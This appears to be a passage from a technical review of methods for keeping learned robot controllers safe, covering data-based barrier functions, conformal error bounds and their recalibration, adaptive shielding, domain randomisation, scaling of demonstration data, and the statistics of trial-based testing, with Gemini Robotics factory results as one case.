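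Avoiding a collision can also conflict with staying close to the data. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) reports that filters based on control barrier functions often push a robot that imitates demonstrations into states the demonstrations never covered. An arm that swerves to avoid a person may end up in a pose from which its controller behaves unpredictably. The paper instead proposes slowing or stopping the robot along its planned path.

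### Separating "safe" from "familiar"

In-distribution barrier functions treat an undemonstrated detour as unsafe even when it is harmless. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, criticise earlier filters learned from recorded data for underestimating the true safe region in this way. In their method, the designer supplies a margin ℓ(x), such as the distance to an obstacle, which is negative in a failure. The barrier function then satisfies

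B(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of B(x′) }

where x′ is the next state. This has the same structure as the Lyapunov density model, with a physical margin in place of density: B is the smallest margin on the best future path. The data no longer define which states are safe. They only limit which commands the learner may consider.

That limit matters because the maximum covers every possible command, and the value of B after an unrecorded command would be a guess. V-OCBF fits B only to the outcomes of recorded commands. An estimate that is too low by y has a loss of τy², and one that is too high by y has a loss of (1 − τ)y². Suppose two equally common commands lead to margins of 0.2 and 0.8. Raising τ from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the estimate from the mean, 0.5, to 0.74, which is close to the outcome of the better command.

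Raising τ toward 1 brings the estimate closer to the best outcome but also gives lucky outcomes more influence. In a simulated hopper with a speed limit, the reward rose from 97 at τ = 0.5 to 770 at τ = 0.9, with no recorded violations at either setting. At τ = 0.99, the reward fell to 527 and violations appeared.

Training B does not require a dynamics model, but the filter needs one in operation to calculate how each command changes B. Tayal and colleagues measured the effect of learning that model, using a simulated vehicle that had to avoid a round obstacle:

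| Controller | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|
| Imitation of the data, no filter | 48.9% |
| With an in-distribution barrier function | 92.9% |
| With V-OCBF, learned dynamics in the filter | 98.3% |
| With V-OCBF, known dynamics in the filter | 99.5% |
| With a barrier function trained through learned dynamics | 94.6% |

Using the learned model during training did more harm than using it in the filter, which Tayal and colleagues attribute to the model's predictions for commands outside the data. They consider the filter's results with learned and known dynamics close, but the collision rates were 1.7% and 0.5%. Each rate varied by about half a percentage point between seeds, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The advantage over in-distribution barrier functions may come partly from the margin ℓ, since those functions were designed to work without one. Tayal and colleagues acknowledge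 that their barrier function is not a verified certificate and that the evidence for its safety is empirical.

### Where familiarity is not enough

High density does not guarantee accuracy, so Kang and colleagues have to assume a link between the two. In one result, they assume that the effect of model error on the reward is at most a constant divided by √P, so quadrupling the density halves this limit. The assumption is reasonable for random noise, but not for a systematic error such as the one from repeated braking tests at 0.5 m/s.

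Even a wrong prediction can resemble the training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car whose image-based model was trained without data from one of the failure regions. When a planned path entered that region, the model predicted the car would jump to a safe, familiar state. In a related test, a filter that used only the density of predicted states detected 56% of the unsafe states. Using the density of states and commands together raised this to 87%, and a measure of disagreement among several models raised it to 95%. But Seo and colleagues caution that predictions can be wrong even for transitions that count as familiar.

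They also measured the trade-off between safety and performance in a simulated task where a robot arm pulls the middle block from a stack of three. Without a filter, 41% of runs failed. With a filter that avoided both known failures and unfamiliar transitions, 20% failed and 8% ran out of time. With a variant that did not separate missing data from ordinary randomness, slightly fewer runs failed (18%), but 28% ran out of time.

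States that are common in the training data can still be unsafe. If the recordings include many crashes, the states leading up to a crash have a high density. Castañeda and colleagues therefore require that the recordings contain no state from which failure is inevitable, and they leave it to the demonstrator to judge which states those are.

Another objection is that the constraint is learned from the same data as the model it is meant to protect, so it can fail in the same places. Kang accepts this but replies that the guarantee weakens in proportion to the learning errors, and that even an imperfect constraint beat a one-step density threshold in the experiments. The experimental result is more persuasive, because the theoretical bound can be loose. With camera images, compression adds another source of error. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026)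 notes that a filter can distinguish only what the compressed image retains. *When World Models Lie* (2026) adds that errors in the learned dynamics can carry over into the learned safety values.

The approach offers little protection against environmental shift. Like the standard deviation of a Gaussian process, P does not change when the floor becomes wet. The theorem about level sets no longer applies because it relies on the old dynamics. A command that used to keep the robot among familiar states may now carry it out of them. Tayal and colleagues added random noise of up to 20% of the possible command, and 97.9% of runs stayed safe. But random noise largely cancels out from step to step, whereas a wet floor weakens the brakes every time the robot uses them.

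A camera might detect the change, since a wet floor looks different from a dry one. The filter may then treat every command as unfamiliar and have none to recommend. Seo and colleagues assume that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions occur during operation, and they call for a separate monitor to detect when the system is no longer reliable.

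## The case for recalibrating error bounds as the controller changes

A model can be wrong even where training data are plentiful, and a density estimate does not show how large the error is. The most direct way to measure the error is to run the controller and compare the model's predictions with what happened. The measured error can then be built into the controller as a margin. Advocates of this approach prefer measured error bounds to assumed ones. They accept that a measurement is no longer valid once the controller changes, so the error has to be measured again.

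### From past errors to a bound

Conformal prediction gets its bound by ranking past errors. Suppose a robot has completed n runs under one controller, and let the score of a run be the model's largest prediction error at any moment in it. For a bound that fails with probability at most α, sort the scores, compute

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up, and take the k-th smallest score, q. The next run's score is then at most q with a probability of at least 1 − α.

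The proof needs only exchangeability, which means that the n + 1 scores are equally likely to occur in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank, so its chance of being among the k smallest is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The argument does not depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the model, although a bad model results in a large q. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, but consecutive moments within a run usually are not. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each run of a two-armed robot a single score.

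With 19 runs and α = 0.05, k is 19, so the bound is the largest recorded score. With 18 runs, k is still 19, which exceeds the number of scores, so the formula gives no finite bound. A 99.9% bound needs at least 999 runs.

Using one score per run also makes the probability apply to the whole run. In *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*, Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead calibrate a separate bound for each moment of a plan among moving obstacles, and prove that in the worst case the failure probabilities add up. To keep the total over fifty moments at 5%, each bound can have only a 0.1% chance of failing, which again requires 999 calibration samples.

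The stated probability is an average over possible sets of calibration runs, and a particular set can happen to have small errors, which makes the bound too low. If the errors vary continuously, about 38% of sets of 19 runs give a bound that covers less than 95% of future runs, and about 14% give one that covers less than 90%. Using more runs makes large shortfalls rarer.

### When the new runs differ from the old

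The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. "The score is at most q" is one such event, so if the new run comes from a different distribution,

probability that the bound holds ≥ 1 − α − total variation distance

Suppose all of a robot's calibration runs were on dry floors and 5% of its later runs are on wet ones. The distance is then at most 0.05, and a 95% bound could hold in as few as about 90% of runs. In the earlier example of a model with the wrong sign, the distance was 1, which leaves no guarantee.

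Total variation can also overstate the effect of a small shift. If every old error lies between 50 and 51 cm and every new one is 2 cm larger, the distance is again 1. Yet adding 2 cm to q would fully restore the guarantee. For control, knowing how far each error can move is more useful than knowing how much the two distributions overlap.

### The car and the pedestrian

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) shows why the distributions differ with the example of a car that has to pass a pedestrian. The car predicts the pedestrian's path, draws a circle of radius r around each predicted position, and plans a route that keeps a set distance from every circle. The radius comes from conformal prediction on earlier encounters.

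Suppose the car drove slowly in those encounters and the pedestrians stayed within half a metre of the prediction. With a radius that small, the planner finds a faster route that passes closer to them. Pedestrians react differently to a fast, close car than to a slow one, so the half-metre radius comes from encounters that no longer take place. New runs would give a new radius, which would produce a new plan and new reactions. This is the same circular problem as in the wrong-sign example, but here it arises because people react to the car.

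Varied calibration data can reduce the problem. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) control robots from camera images and calibrate their model's errors on runs with randomised starting states and goals. They also keep the planned states inside a region that contains most of the calibration data. Their guarantee still assumes that the errors under the final controller are exchangeable with the calibration errors. Randomised runs make this assumption plausible but don't prove it.

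### Limiting the effect of each update

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues break the circle by allowing in advance for the effect of each update. Imagine the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, meeting two different plans. If the car and the pedestrian both respond smoothly, the pedestrian's two paths differ by at most β times the largest difference between the car's commands. The prediction error can then grow by no more than that, so a safe new radius satisfies

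r_new ≥ q + β × (largest change in command)

The new commands depend on the new radius, so both sides contain the unknown. If the commands change by at most L for each metre of change in the radius, and κ = βL, it is enough that

r_new ≥ q + κ |r_new − r_old|

When κ is below 1, the smallest solution is

r_new = (q + κ r_old)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r_old

r_new = (q − κ r_old)/(1 − κ) if q > r_old

Suppose the car starts with a cautious radius of 2 m, the runs give q = 0.8 m, and κ is 0.5. Moving straight to 0.8 m would change the radius by 1.2 m, which could raise the errors by 0.6 m, to 1.4 m. The rule instead sets the radius to 1.2 m. This 0.8 m change can raise the errors by 0.4 m, to 1.2 m, which the new radius still covers. The radius then falls to 1.0 m if the next runs give q = 0.9 m, or rises to 1.4 m if they give q = 1.3 m.

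To guard against a lucky calibration set, the method picks a higher score than the basic formula does:

k = ⌈n(1 − α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)))⌉

With α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 200 runs, q is the 198th smallest score rather than the 181st. The theorem then guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ over the calibration data, that under the next plan the car keeps its distance throughout a run with probability at least 1 − α.

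That result rests on several assumptions:

- The first radius is already safe. The researchers suggest choosing one large enough for any plan the car might use.
- The designer knows Lipschitz constants for the motion of the car and for the pedestrian's reaction. The explicit rule also needs one for the planner's response to the radius.
- The planner can find a route at the new radius. In a narrow street, a car that must stay 2 m outside every circle may have none.
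- The pedestrians' intentions follow the same distribution in every round, and so does the rule by which they react.

In June 2026, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues applied the same scheme to errors in a model of the robot's own dynamics. The score is the largest model error during a run, and q enters the barrier condition as an extra margin. This version assumes that the dynamics contain no random disturbance, so runs differ only in their starting states. It also assumes that the starting states all come from the same distribution. Finally, it needs a barrier function that allows at least one acceptable command at every state with the margin included.

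Conformal prediction is attractive partly because measuring q takes no Lipschitz constant, but carrying q over to a new controller does require one. The constant can be very pessimistic because β accumulates worst cases over the whole run. In the simulated version of the pedestrian example, a run lasts 50 steps, or five seconds. If the car and the pedestrian never come closer than 0.8 m, the formula in the proof gives a β of about 190, so the bound on how far a change of 0.1 m/s in the car's commands could move the pedestrian is 19 m. In the simulation, the car can push the pedestrian at no more than 1 m/s, which is 5 m in a whole run. With such a large β, κ would stay below 1 only if the planner hardly responded to the radius. In both papers, the designer can therefore estimate β from data instead, but the chance that this estimate is too low reduces the confidence in the guarantee.

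A separate theorem shows that the bound settles near a fixed value when κ is below 1/3. Safety in each round doesn't depend on the bound settling. The bound also settled in the tests with κ = 0.6 (several quadcopters) and κ = 0.8 (a pendulum), even though both values are above 1/3.

### What the simulations found

In the car simulation, the pedestrian walks at 0.5 m/s and moves away from the car, but the prediction deliberately ignores that reaction. Each round used 1,000 runs, and the target coverage was 90%. With recalibration each round and an allowance for the update, the radius shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78 m, and the bound kept holding in the required share of runs. Without that allowance, coverage dropped to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered once the radius had stabilised. Calibrating only once, at the start, gave a radius of about 0.54 m that almost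 never covered the pedestrian's actual path. The size of these failures under such a mild interaction suggests that the circular problem matters in practice.

The quadcopter test is less clear. For one quadcopter flying among five others, the radius fell from 8 m to about 1 m while the reward for progress rose from 1.6 to 2.68, but no quadcopter crashed under any of the rules. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other five had learned to avoid collisions in training, so they reacted little to the changes. The radius was the largest of five individual 90% bounds, so it covers each neighbour 90% of the time but does not by itself guarantee 90% coverage of all five at once.

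The June 2026 paper has a similar result for a simulated robot in a maze of 17 round obstacles, again with a 90% target:

| Margin for model error | Final margin | Runs in which the margin covered the error | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 26.2% |
| Calibrated once | 2.25 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrated without an allowance | 2.34 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrated with an allowance | 2.38 | 99.8% | 100% |

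The simpler rules missed their statistical target but caused no collisions. One likely reason is that the barrier condition is built for a full-size error pointing straight at the obstacle, which is rare. The maze results are therefore strong evidence for using a measured margin but much weaker evidence for the allowance, at least for avoiding collisions. On the pendulum, one calibration worked about as well as ten rounds of recalibration.

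The shift can also have the opposite effect. In a last simulation, of a quadcopter flying between columns, larger margins increased the model error because they made the quadcopter stop and turn sharply near the columns, where the model was least accurate. An error bound calibrated on a controller with large margins can therefore be larger than necessary for one with smaller margins.

### Adjusting the bound after every step

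The episodic methods keep the bound fixed during a run. Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, changes it continually. As Liang and colleagues describe it, feedback steers the actual rate of misses towards a target without assuming exchangeability. A simple version updates the bound after each step by

new bound = old bound + η × (miss − α)

where "miss" is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.05 and η = 10 cm, a miss raises the bound by 9.5 cm and a success lowers it by 0.5 cm. Adding up the changes over T steps gives

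share of misses = α + (final bound − first bound)/(ηT)

If the errors have some maximum size, the bound stays within a limited range, so the last term goes to zero as T grows. This holds for any sequence of errors, even one from a changing environment.

However, the result concerns only the long-run average miss rate. Over 10,000 steps, a 5% rate allows 500 misses, and all of them could fall on the same icy stretch. The bound also rises only after a miss, which could be too late for the braking robot on the mopped floor.

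Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) reduce that delay in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* by adapting the model as well as the bound. Their robots cannot directly measure the friction, mass, damping, inertia and gravity that affect their motion. As in Neural-Fly, a neural network supplies fixed features, and the robot fits a few coefficients to its latest movements by least squares. The trained controller receives these coefficients as an extra input. Near a hazard, a shield samples several commands from the controller, predicts the outcome of each and subtracts a margin based on the adaptive bound. It then picks at random among the highest-scoring commands that pass. If none passes, the shield uses the command with the best score, even though that command is not certified, so that the robot can still act.

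For this design, Kwon and colleagues prove that

long-run rate of violations ≤ δ + ε(1 − δ)

where δ is the probability that a prediction error exceeds its bound, and ε allows for steps at which the shield finds no safe command. With δ = 2% and ε = 10%, the limit is 11.8%. This is a Level I guarantee, since it limits only an average. It also assumes that the bound holds with probability 1 − δ at each step, which is more than adaptive conformal prediction promises.

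The experiments covered two simulated robots and four tasks. Kwon and colleagues drew the hidden parameters from 0.3 to 1.7 in training, then from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5 in testing, where they also added obstacles. Combined with a training objective that discourages risky commands, the shield gave a consistently good balance between reward and violations. The competing methods did worse overall even though they received the true parameters. The shield ran its full check in 7% to 29% of steps and made episodes 5% to 45% slower to compute.

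This is encouraging evidence about environmental shift, the weak point of most methods so far. But the network that supplies the features was trained on 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, and the parameters stayed constant within each episode. A floor that turns slippery halfway through a run is a harder case. Kwon and colleagues also warn of false confidence where the training data cover extreme dynamics poorly.

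### Guarding against a set of distributions

Distributionally robust control is a more cautious approach in which the designer chooses a set of distributions, usually all those within some distance of a reference, and requires the controller to work for every one. A common measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. In the example where every error grew by 2 cm, the Wasserstein distance is 2 cm, which describes the change far better than a total variation distance of 1.

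A limit on the Wasserstein distance between a robot's predicted and actual positions gives a safety margin. If the distance at some moment is 5 cm, the predicted and actual positions can be paired so that they are 5 cm apart on average, and at most 10% of the pairs can be more than 50 cm apart. If every predicted position is at least 50 cm from an obstacle, the robot therefore has at most a 10% chance of hitting it at that moment. If the root-mean-square distance between pairs is also at most 5 cm, the chance is at most 1%.

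The size of the set is hard to choose. Most methods of this kind assume it or derive it from samples of the true disturbance. In *L1-DRAC*, Gahlawat and colleagues instead add a fast feedback loop that estimates and cancels the unknown forces. They prove that this keeps the robot's true state distribution within a precomputed Wasserstein distance of the distribution that the model predicts. Because the controller enforces the set, the designer can plan with the model and add the distance as a margin.

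*L1-DRAC* needs no calibration runs, and it allows the unknown forces to depend on the state and have no overall maximum. The designer must still know how commands enter the dynamics, and needs a stable nominal model and a limit on how quickly the unknown forces grow with the state. The method that *L1-DRAC* extends has flown on a NASA subscale aircraft and a Learjet. Those flights are evidence that the feedback loop works, but they did not test the new guarantee about distributions.

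### Rare failures and changed surroundings

Most of the tests above aim for 90%, which is far too low for a robot near people. The pedestrian experiment has 20 rounds of 1,000 runs, so a 90% target allows the car to come too close about 2,000 times. This does no harm in simulation, but calibrating on a simulated pedestrian introduces another shift, from simulated people to real ones.

Stricter targets require many more runs. At 95% confidence, the formula for k requires at least 150 runs per update for a 90% bound and about 1.5 million for a 99.9% bound. Much of the second figure comes from a loose inequality. An exact calculation, like those that bound failure rates from plain trial counts, requires about 3,000 runs if the bound is the largest score. At a minute each, that is 50 hours of operation per update. Confidence that all the bounds are valid also falls with repeated updates. After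 20 updates at 95% confidence each, there is no useful guarantee that all 20 bounds are valid, so the designer has to set a higher confidence level for each update.

Environmental shift is the more serious objection. The constant β limits how much the errors change with a new controller only if the environment stays the same. If rain makes pedestrians hurry, the rule governing their movement has changed, and neither q nor the allowance covers that change. The same is true of the braking robot on the mopped floor. A designer who knows about the water can add its effect to the margin in advance, but must estimate that effect from something other than the calibration data.

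Other forms of conformal prediction need similar information. Weighted versions give more weight to calibration runs that resemble the new conditions, so they need an estimate of how much more likely each run has become. Robust versions need the size of the set of distributions they guard against. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues list both problems as reasons for separately handling shift caused by the controller, because the designer at least chooses how large the next change will be.

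Ward and colleagues, who studied two-armed robots handling cables in data centres, acknowledge that conformal guarantees do not strictly hold after deployment, because hardware wears, sensors drift, and the surroundings or operators' behaviour can change. They recommend recalibrating during long use. Their own system uses conformal prediction to flag a run when the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold set on normal runs. In a simulated pushing task, halving or removing the friction generally raised the uncertainty, so engineers could use these flags to detect when a bound no longer holds. As long as normal runs stay exchangeable, the threshold limits how often they are flagged by mistake, but not how often real changes are missed, because the calibration runs contain no such changes.

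## The case for broad data and testing by trial

Calibration runs on dry floors with new motors cannot show how a robot will behave on wet floors with worn motors. Researchers who favour broad data would put all of these conditions into the training set. They treat sparsity as a matter of scale, and expect that a controller that has learned from enough robots, places and simulations will rarely meet anything truly unfamiliar. They test safety by running the controller many times and counting the failures, and seldom try to prove that it is safe.

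Developers had usually trained a model on a single task over and over until it succeeded. Google's *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models* describes the team's decision to use "broad task learning" on a huge number of tasks instead. The team expected the models to start generalising after a while, and they did.

### Demonstrations and simulators

People can supply broad data by steering a robot or holding a gripper themselves, and a large network learns to produce the movements they made. Many of these networks are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They start from a model already trained on text and images, so they do not have to learn what a cup looks like from robot data. But Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that recognising a new cup does not mean knowing how to grip it. An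 image can show a cup's shape and still leave its weight and friction uncertain.

Data can also come from reinforcement learning in a simulator, where thousands of robots can practise at once and falls cause no damage. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. But the policy may learn the simulator's quirks. Domain randomisation changes the simulator's settings from run to run, so the policy has to work across a range of masses, frictions or delays. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, trace the method to Tobin and colleagues (2017).

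Suppose the braking robot trains in a simulator where the loss of braking varies evenly between 0 and 1.5 m/s². From 3 m/s it needs between 1.5 and 3 m to stop. If the policy cannot sense the loss, it has to pick one distance from the wall at which to brake. Braking at 3 m avoids every simulated collision and would also have worked on the mopped floor, where the robot needs 2.5 m. But the policy only learns to do this if the penalty for a collision is large enough. If the reward subtracts 1 point for each metre of braking distance and 2 points for a collision, the policy scores best on average by braking at 2.45 m, and the robot hits the wall in 22% of simulated runs. If the collision penalty is 3 points or more, the policy brakes at 3 m. On ice that reduces braking by 2 m/s², the robot needs 4.5 m and hits the wall whichever penalty was used.

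A policy that keeps a record of its recent motion can do better, because it can brake early, measure how well the brakes grip and adjust. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI trained such a policy and automatically widened the ranges of the randomized simulation settings as it improved. After the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice, the real hand solved the cube around 60% of the time, and 20% of the time from the hardest scrambles.

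### Thirty-two objects and thirty-two places

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured how much variety in objects and places helps. The researchers used hand-held grippers to record people pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. For each task, they collected about 120 demonstrations with each of 32 objects in one place, and did the same with one object in each of 32 places and with a different object in each of 32 places. They trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these objects, places or object-place pairs, using anywhere from a small fraction to all of the demonstrations.

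Every test used objects or places that were missing from the training data. To test new objects, for example, a robot made five attempts with each of eight objects, and a tester graded each step of the task from 0 to 3. Testers alternated between policies trained on different amounts of data, in random order and from identical starting positions, which made it harder to favour one.

With 8 training objects, the average score was above 0.8 out of 1, and with 32 it was above 0.9. New places were harder for the policies than new objects. Training on half of the demonstrations from each place worked almost as well as training on all of them. The researchers then tried two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, using many places with one object and about 50 demonstrations in each. Four people collected the data in an afternoon, and the policies succeeded about 90% of the time in eight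 new places with new objects.

This is good evidence that variety matters more than volume, and 1,600 demonstrations is a surprisingly small number for 32 places. The result is less encouraging about the remaining failures, because performance in the study followed a rough power law, which approaches perfection slowly. Suppose the shortfall from a perfect score is 0.2 with 8 objects and 0.1 with 32, so that each fourfold increase halves it. A shortfall of 0.01 would then take 3,200 objects, and 0.001 would take 320,000.

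### How much real data randomisation needs

Fujinami and colleagues analyse the case where the ranges over which a simulator randomises its parameters come from N experiments on a real robot with the linear dynamics that Dean and colleagues assumed. The experiments give an estimate of the matrices A and B, and an ellipsoid around it that contains the true values with a stated probability. The researchers compare three ways of designing a controller from these results by how much each controller's cost exceeds that of the best controller for the true system.

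| Method | What the designer minimises | Extra cost for large N, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | Cost for the estimated system | tr(HF⁻¹)/N |
| Domain randomisation | Average cost over systems drawn from the ellipsoid | tr(HF⁻¹)/N |
| Robust control | Largest extra cost for any system in the ellipsoid | d‖HF⁻¹‖/N |

F measures how informative each experiment is, H measures how sensitive the cost is to errors in the estimate, and d is the number of unknowns. If four unknowns contribute 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to the extra cost, the first two bounds depend on the sum, 1.3, while the bound for robust control depends on four times the largest contribution, which is 4. No method can beat the rate tr(HF⁻¹)/N, so domain randomisation is as efficient as possible once data are plentiful.

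This result depends on the ranges shrinking as the data grow. The width of the ellipsoid shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The researchers' more general bound contains a term proportional to the variance of the random systems. If an engineer fixes the ranges by judgement, that term remains however much data is collected. This fits the observation by Schoellig and colleagues that randomised training reduces performance somewhat.

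When data are scarce, robust control has the advantage because it can stabilise the robot with a rougher estimate. Fujinami and colleagues expect domain randomisation to fall between robust control and certainty equivalence in this setting, and their simulations support this. But their proof requires more experiments for domain randomisation than for certainty equivalence, so the theory does not yet explain why randomisation works so well in practice. Averaging over the random systems gives some protection, because a controller that fails to stabilise any appreciable share of them has an infinite average cost, but this protection does not extend to systems outside the ellipsoid.

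### A gap of 100,000 years

Whether robots can repeat the success of language models depends partly on how much data they need. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in *Good Old-Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000-Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) that a person would take about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. This is roughly right for 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which would take some 86,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. The largest open collection of robot data in 2024 held over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. If each lasts half a minute, they total about one year. Goldberg concludes that engineers should first use conventional methods to make robots useful, then let the working robots collect data.

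Optimists first reply that robot data are growing fast. The start-up Generalist AI reported in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of manipulation data, or about 31 years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate it would need about 1,700 years to close the gap, or about 11 if the rate doubled every year. Optimists can also question the comparison, because a robot policy that starts from a language model inherits much of what the text contains, and the towel-folding policy needed only an afternoon of demonstrations.

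People who build these systems are cautious. Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, said robots still learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Google still considers the need for substantial physical data a challenge and hopes simulation will help meet that need.

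For safety, total hours of data are probably the wrong thing to argue about. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that real-world datasets rarely contain catastrophic failures. A hundred thousand years of uneventful work could still leave little data on the few seconds before an accident.

### Brackets on a production line

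The strongest current example of the approach is a vision-language-action model from Google DeepMind, announced by Parada (2026) in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on 10 November 2026. Its July predecessor, Gemini Robotics 2, scored 74% to 90% in tests with two-finger grippers but 32% to 92% with five-finger hands, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Google DeepMind tested the new model on more than 200 tasks, and success rates rose by 30% to 100% over earlier models, depending on the type of task. 智东西's Chinese report on the launch, *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), lists some of the gains: from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging cup, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

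The factory test took place on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that Apollo 2 humanoid robots picked loose metal brackets and placed them in designated containers, succeeding 96% of the time. Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands while a second model tracked the workflow. The head of Apptronik, which makes the robots, said that after a few weeks of additional training, performance dropped only slightly when the robots moved to the real line. This is direct evidence about distribution shift, but it comes from an interested party and doesn't include the size of the drop.

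宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, adds that Google has not disclosed the number of trials, their length or the pace of the line. The number of trials matters because a small sample leaves the true failure rate uncertain. With 24 successes in 25 trials, that rate could be as high as 18% at 95% confidence, and with 96 in 100, it could be as high as 9%. Even if the true rate were exactly 4%, a robot that packs one bracket a minute would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift.

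A misplaced bracket is usually a nuisance rather than a hazard, so the 96% figure measures usefulness much more than safety. Google DeepMind's models are designed to stop work when a person enters their area, but the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### What a run of successes can show

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* reports that a policy's error on held-out demonstrations often failed to predict how well the robot performed. The researchers therefore had to test policies by running the robot, which they did more than 15,000 times.

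The statistics are simple. If a robot fails with probability p in each independent trial, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 100 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 3%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Time for one robot at a minute per trial |
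|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 7 months |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 5.7 years |

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the last row would require 4.7 million trials. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) consider the testing for "five nines" of reliability (the second row) infeasible. Whether it is feasible depends on the robot. A hundred robots could finish three million one-minute trials in three weeks, if failures were harmless enough to risk.

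Driverless cars come closest to testing on this scale. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that such cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. This calculation applies the 3/n rule, counting each mile as a trial. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for the driverless taxi company Waymo, reported that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

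That is impressive, and no proof in the earlier sections covers anything as complicated as city traffic. But 56.7 million miles is a small sample for measuring deaths. Human drivers would average about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so an equally dangerous fleet would have a 54% chance of recording none. Waymo's cars have driven much further since.

### The same conditions and the same software

Like a conformal bound, the 3/n rule holds only if later runs come from the same conditions as the trials. If a robot completes 3,000 trials on dry floors without a failure, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate. But if 1% of its later runs are on wet floors and it always fails on them, its overall failure rate is at least 1%.

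Repeated trials in the same place also provide less evidence than they seem to. If a policy either works in a building or doesn't, a thousand trials in one building provide no more evidence than one. Eight buildings without a problem are still consistent with problems in up to 31% of all buildings. Advocates of broad data can answer this by testing in more places, and the scaling study is a good example because it tested only in new ones. Waymo's record covers a few American cities with little snow, so it would be a mistake to apply its percentages to a winter in Minneapolis.

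Each new version of the software needs new trials, just as a new controller needs a new conformal bound. This is awkward for an approach whose main promise is that the policy keeps improving with data. A company that retrains every month must either collect its three million trials within that month or argue that the versions are similar enough to pool their trials. That argument may well be reasonable, but it relies on the kind of assumption that trials were supposed to replace.

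### A large policy with a separate safety layer

Some researchers would keep the large policy and put a smaller safety layer that they can check between it and the motors. Suppose the policy proposes something dangerous in 1 run in 1,000, and the safety layer misses 1 such proposal in 1,000. If the two fail independently, accidents happen in one run in a million, and engineers could establish each component's failure rate with 3,000 suitable trials. But if the safety layer misses a tenth of the policy's dangerous proposals, because the same unusual scene confuses both, the accident rate is 1 in 10,000.

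Kim and colleagues argue that a safety layer separate from the policy is necessary, because training the policy to be safe leaves nothing to stop it when it fails in a new situation. An ordinary safety filter can prevent a collision, but it cannot detect that a robot is handing someone a knife in a dangerous way. They therefore propose a monitoring layer that assesses what the robot perceives, plans and is about to do, along with two gates that the policy cannot bypass. A "decision gate" can reject a plan based on these assessments, and an "action gate", which is a safety filter, checks each command.

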